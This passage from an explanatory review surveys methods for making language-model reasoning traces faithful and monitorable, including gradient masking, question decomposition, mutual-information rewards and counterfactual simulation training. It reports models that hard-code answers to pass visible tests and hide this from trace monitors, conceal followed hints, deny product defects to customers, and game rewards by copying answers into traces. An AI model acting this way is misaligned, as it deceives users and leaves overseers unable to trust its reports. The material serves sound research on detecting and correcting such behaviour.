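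To measure sufficiency, the researchers gave the trace to a second model and measured its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties, they tried blocking the network's attention to the prompt or the trace and measuring how much the answer's probabilities shifted. They also used gradients, which show how much a tiny change in the network's representation of each token would affect the answer. If these sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the trace's is 0.7. If the trace is faithful, its share should be large and the prompt's should be small.

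To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so in 54.3%. As expected, Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the uncertainty and gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on the attention-blocking measure of necessity. The researchers therefore relied mainly on gradients, though one pair of models is weak evidence for that choice. They describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of the internal computation.

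### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning. Their four methods leave the reward alone and alter how the update turns it into parameter changes:

- The **update mask** stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the software calculates the update.
- The **gradient mask** leaves this calculation intact but prevents the update from strengthening attention from the answer to the prompt.
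- **CoT gradient** lets only the positions of the trace's tokens contribute to the parameter changes.
- **FACT** distorts the network's representation of the prompt during the update, so that relying on it directly pays off less.

All four apply only during the update. The finished model can still look at the prompt when it answers.

A one-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a "Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to copy the guesses, so its accuracy levelled off at about 75%. It followed wrong guesses increasingly often but rarely included them in its trace. With all four methods, the guess appeared in the trace much more often. CoT gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

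This measure counts a trace as mentioning the hint if it contains the guessed number. If the model copied the guess and the trace ended by stating the model's answer, the trace would count even if it never mentioned a professor.

A second test is more convincing. The researchers changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace and compared how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

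(shift from trace − shift from prompt) ÷ (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

If changing the trace causes a shift of 3 and changing the prompt causes a shift of 1, the result is 0.5. Under ordinary training, the result became increasingly negative, so the prompt was gaining influence over the answer relative to the trace. The result stayed near or above zero with CoT gradient and the two masks, but was less consistent with FACT.

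Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They soon learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected output for each visible test. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

After ordinary training, the traces almost never showed this trick and contained general discussion of debugging instead. CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT made the trick visible much more often, but the gradient mask did not, although it had helped in arithmetic. In the printed examples, the trace contains a draft of the cheating program, which the model then repeats as its answer. A monitor could easily catch this draft, but the trace doesn't show the decision to cheat that led to it.

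The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a situation absent from training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 DAPO-Math problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared ordinary training with CoT gradient and left out the masks, which need too much computation at this size. The two versions were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to disclose the hints it followed. With CoT gradient, explicit disclosure stayed stable and implicit disclosure rose to about 90%.

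This is the study's best evidence because nobody had rewarded the model for mentioning hints. It also shows that a trace can become more informative without the model becoming harder to mislead.

### Systems that force the answer through the text

Another approach is to build the system so that the model cannot reach its answer without using the trace. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into simpler ones and answer each in a separate context, without seeing the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and combines the answers. They used only prompts, with no further training.

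| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when a user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions in a single context produced most of the increase in the answer's dependence on the written steps, but it made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion, which its traces never mentioned. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence but did not remove it, because the model sees the original prompt when it chooses the sub-questions and when it combines the answers.

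Selection-inference, a system by Creswell and colleagues, is stricter. One module selects facts from a supplied text, such as "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". The other module receives only those facts, not the question, and concludes that Emily is afraid of mice. To stop the first module from inventing facts, the system has it score the sentences in the text and takes the highest-scoring ones. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a later version that keeps this restriction. On ten sets of logic problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75% right this way, compared with 41.32% with an ordinary trace. But the system needs a text that contains all the relevant facts, and most questions don't come with one.

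*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar restriction to general questions. The model writes a trace, then has to predict the answer from the trace alone, with the question removed. Training rewards traces that make the correct answer more probable. Compared with a version that could still see the question, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1% on GSM8K and from 68.7% to 55.5% on MMLU, but rose slightly on ARC-Challenge, from 78.6% to 79.9%. Damaging the trace lowered the restricted model's accuracy by 25 points more than the unrestricted version's on ARC-Challenge, but by only about 5 points more on GSM8K. The restriction's effects on accuracy and on dependence on the trace therefore both varied heavily by task.

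Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on altered traces, misleading questions and traces without questions. Separately, they blocked its attention to the question while it answered. On easy science questions, replacing the trace with dots changed 4.2% of the original model's answers. Training alone raised this to 7.8%, blocking alone to 61.0%, and the two together to 63.6%. Some of the increase from blocking is unavoidable, because a model that sees neither the question nor the trace has to guess from the answer options. Still, accuracy did not fall, and the comparison suggests that training on altered traces does little to stop a model from answering directly from the question when it can.

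### What a trace can hide when the answer depends on it

Blocking attention to the question still leaves information about the question in the network. When Model B writes "17 × 20 = 340", each run also processes 17 and 24, and its activations at the trace positions may already contain 408. If the answer's tokens can attend to those activations, they can get 408 from them without using 340. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the question can remain in these activations.

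Viteri and colleagues prevent this by removing the question, so that the second pass reads only the trace. But Model B could still work out 408 while reading the question and then write the usual three lines. The second pass would read 408 from the last line, and the answer would depend completely on the trace. For this reason, Viteri and colleagues say that their method makes a trace sufficient for the answer but does not guarantee that it matches the internal computation.

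The text might also carry information in a code that only the model can use. To test for this, Viteri and colleagues gave one model's GSM8K traces to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2. The traces became more useful to all of them as the first model's training progressed, so at least some of the useful information was in ordinary language.

Other experiments show that training on traces can help a model even when their content is irrelevant to the problem. Valmeekam and Palod (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems with traces that a program could check. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The result may not hold for harder tasks. In a similar test on school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that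 models trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind models trained on correct ones as problems required more operations. This fits the idea that the content of the steps matters most when a problem is too long to solve without them.

Even an ordinary, readable trace that fully determines the answer can leave out why the model wrote it. In the comparison of two suppliers, the written costs settle the answer, and changing the assumed delivery schedule would change it. The trace never mentions the manager's preference, but knowing it would not help a reader of the trace predict the answer, because the preference influenced the answer only through that written assumption. The trace is therefore sufficient, complete and necessary in Jia and colleagues' sense.

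## Training traces to predict the model's own output

FRODO and the information-flow methods try to make a model use its trace. Two methods from 2026 instead reward a trace for how well it lets a reader predict what the model does, and neither needs people to label steps. Both train traces directly, which OpenAI's policy rules out for its leading models.

### Mutual information between trace and output

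Bakker and Anwar train models to write traces that carry as much information as possible about the output that follows. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a model cheats on half of its programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. Half of its traces describe cheating, and the other half describe an honest solution. The table shows three ways to pair the traces with the programs.

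| | Both cheat | Only the trace cheats | Only the program cheats | Both honest | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Usually match | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.28 bits |
| Always match | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |

Before reading the trace, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about whether the program cheats. In the middle row, a reader who has seen the trace guesses correctly 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The trace therefore provides 0.28 bits of information.

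Traces that always described the opposite of the program would also score 1 bit, because mutual information measures predictability, not meaning. If every program cheated, the score would be 0 whatever the traces contained, because there would be no variation to predict.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that this quantity must be above zero for a trace to help a monitor more than the prompt alone does. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the trace will help, because the information may be unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect.

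To turn the measure into a reward, the model makes several attempts at the same question. The software then calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after every trace in the group:

reward = [ln P(output | own trace) − ln (average P(output | each trace))] ÷ output length

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be 0, however well written its own trace was.

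As safeguards, Bakker and Anwar cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces, and penalise the model if a trace leads to different outputs than it did before training, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

### Three models with degraded traces

Bakker and Anwar first tested whether the method could repair traces that earlier training had made less informative. In one model, GPT-OSS-120B, that earlier training had cut the median trace on difficult science questions from 881 tokens to 261. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on how completely and legibly it presented the reasoning, and the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training raised the score to 3.66 and the median length to 384 tokens.

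The model recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, and 42% and 24% on two sets of questions from outside the training data. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that "most or all" of the loss was recovered across the three models. Rewarding longer traces worked about as well in this case.

The results were better for Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to pass visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor that read the trace.

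| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass all tests | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

One task was to convert degrees to radians. Before the repair, the trace gave the general formula, but the program only returned stored values for the two angles in the visible tests. A repaired model wrote nearly the same program but stated in its trace that it was handling only those specific cases. Although the improvement is large and trace length explains little of it, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

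The model also cheated far less, although cheating is not part of the reward. Bakker and Anwar distinguish "revelation", in which the model keeps its behaviour and describes it openly, from "replacement", in which it switches to a different trace with different behaviour. They suspect that honest solutions were easier for this model to reach than openly described cheating, because its earlier training had punished such cheating.

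The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and warned it about a monitor. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the repair, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The repair was again partial, since the model had almost never denied defects before it was trained on the documents.

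### Models without induced damage

Bakker and Anwar also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three collections of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the model's trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers, so guessing gives 50%.

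| Requests | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

The traces became slightly shorter, and a probe of the model's internal activity also predicted safety better. The monitor improved on SORRY-Bench even though the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, so safer behaviour cannot explain the whole gain.

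### Counterfactual simulation training

Mutual information compares several attempts at one question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a trace if it helps a reader predict how the model would answer a different question. Their main version works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and keep a copy without it.
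2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the cued question with the model's trace and answer. Have it predict the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an earlier copy of the model rewrite the trace to describe the cue's effect. Allow ten attempts to produce a trace that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Train the model towards traces that led to correct predictions and away from those that did not.

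In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion, wrote that the act was minor and answered no. It did not say that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically judged unacceptable, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The simulator could now correctly predict that the model would answer yes without the user's opinion.

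The model still defers to the user. Hase and Potts wanted the trace to reveal the cue's influence, not to remove it.

A monitor's score is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers it flags and the share of uninfluenced answers it leaves unflagged. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, the share of influenced answers flagged rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. With a false-alarm rate of exactly 3%, the score would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92. Across four datasets, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. A monitor given only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from changes in the traces.

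Asking Qwen3-235B for honesty, with the whole test described in its prompt, raised its score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from Hase and Potts's training. Rewriting poor traces also worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. On cues absent from training, the rewriting method scored 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67% and made the traces longer. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

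The method helped much less with general questions. In a second version, a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain occurred because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace.

### How these rewards differ from a step annotator's

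In the supplier comparison, an annotator cannot tell that the manager's preference led the model to assume that delivery schedule. Counterfactual simulation training could test for this by removing the manager's remark and checking which supplier the model then recommends. If the recommendation changes, a trace that never mentioned the manager would mislead the simulator and lose reward.

The information reward would probably not penalise this omission. Every attempt in a group has the same prompt, so the manager's preference does not vary between them. Once the trace states the delivery schedule, also mentioning the manager does not make the recommendation easier to predict.

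Neither reward reliably separates the two models that multiply 17 by 24. If every attempt contains correct steps, 408 is equally probable after each attempt, so Models A and B both get an information reward of zero. A simulator asked to predict each model's answer to 17 × 25 would correctly predict 425 for both.

The new signals still have a clear advantage over step labels because they depend on what the model does. An annotator could approve a fluent trace that describes a general algorithm even if the program that follows it hard-codes the tests. The information reward for that trace is low if the model would have been just as likely to write the same program after any other trace.

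### An informative trace and a used one

A trace can predict an output that the model did not derive from it. Suppose the model happens to begin its comparison with "Supplier 2 looks stronger". The resulting internal state may shape both the calculations that follow and the final recommendation. The calculations would then predict the recommendation even if the model never used them.

The information reward requires some part of the trace to affect the output. Two attempts at the same question start from the same network and prompt, so their outputs can differ only because of the tokens sampled during each attempt. But one early sentence may be enough to meet this requirement. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a trace that explains the output post hoc, or contains excerpts of it, can also have positive mutual information with it.

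Bakker and Anwar tested more directly whether models used their traces by giving the unrepaired model traces from the repaired programming models and having it write the programs. It solved 47.6% of the tasks after these traces and 12.0% after its own. The repaired models solved 48.2% after the same traces they had given the unrepaired model. This is good evidence that the programs depended on the traces as a whole.

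It also shows that the training changed which traces the models wrote far more than how they used them. The penalty encourages this by discouraging new responses to old traces. A model that gives the same output after every trace would get zero reward each time and have nothing to learn from.

Bakker and Anwar also cut traces short to measure their influence on the outcome, using the measure from Yu and colleagues, which is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the probability of the outcome. They also had a language model judge whether each output agreed with the plan in its trace.

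| Model | Influence before | Influence after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.034 | 0.094 | 70.5% | 100.0% |
| Programming | 0.022 | 0.135 | 6.8% | 78.6% |

In these two cases, the traces became both more informative and more influential, which is the basis for the reported correlation with faithfulness. On the three collections of harmful requests, the monitor's predictions improved, but the traces did not become more influential. The model less often wrote a plan to comply and then answered safely. On HarmBench, the share of partial traces where this happened fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. Bakker and Anwar cautiously interpret this as greater faithfulness. The trace does predict the answer better, but the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote the plan.

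Another test measured the share of traces with at least one passage that noticeably changed the probability of the answer. On ethical questions with a misleading cue, this share rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap widely and the traces had doubled in length.

Truncating and swapping traces cannot show whether altering a step changes the answer to match, as changing 68 to 78 does for Model A. This also remains unknown for counterfactual simulation training. Researchers first measure a cue's influence, then the rewriting step produces sentences about that influence, and the model learns to write similar sentences. In the donut example, the sentence about the user's perspective correctly predicts the model's behaviour, but the user's opinion might still have affected the answer directly, with the sentence only describing the result.

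### What optimisation could distort

The easiest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the trace. Bakker and Anwar tested this on 50 science questions by replacing each trace with only the final answer. The average information score rose from 0.100 to 0.103 per output token, so the reward gives a model almost no incentive to write reasoning instead of a bare answer. Copies of the output appeared in 34.7% of the repaired programming models' traces. Deleting these copies lowered the monitor's detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%, so they explain little of the improvement.

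More capable models may exploit the information reward more. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with this reward and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The researchers concluded that gaming made no meaningful difference to the score, but the score was about a quarter higher than with an ordinary prompt.

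The penalty on new responses was also essential. Without it, the model with compressed traces wrote 1,931 tokens on average instead of 515, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and its traces became harder to monitor.

Simulator rewards have a different side effect. They can increase a cue's influence on the model while training it to report that influence honestly. The simulator usually predicts that a cue made no difference, so a trace can improve on that prediction mainly when the cue did change the answer. Hase and Potts give such examples five times the normal weight, and warn that a higher weight can make the model follow cues more often.

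A simulator also tests only the changes that researchers think of. Training on cues that favoured an answer raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72%, but training on cues that argued against an answer raised it only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and general questions. When they put the cue only in the altered question, the model wrote its trace without the cue, so the trace could help only if it happened to discuss the right one.

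*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that learn to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and reports that this ability carries over to planted hints. These predictions are separate from the reasoning trace, and the paper does not assume that the models make them by observing their internal states.

Any reward for consistency can change a model's behaviour instead of its description of that behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose which one changes. In its experiments, a model stated rules for handling sensitive requests, again separately from any trace. Adjusting the rules to fit the behaviour raised another model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Adjusting the behaviour to fit the rules cut the failure rate on HarmBench from 15.0% to 0.5%. With a trace, training could make the model either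 admit the manager's influence or stop being influenced, and a reader may not be able to tell which happened.
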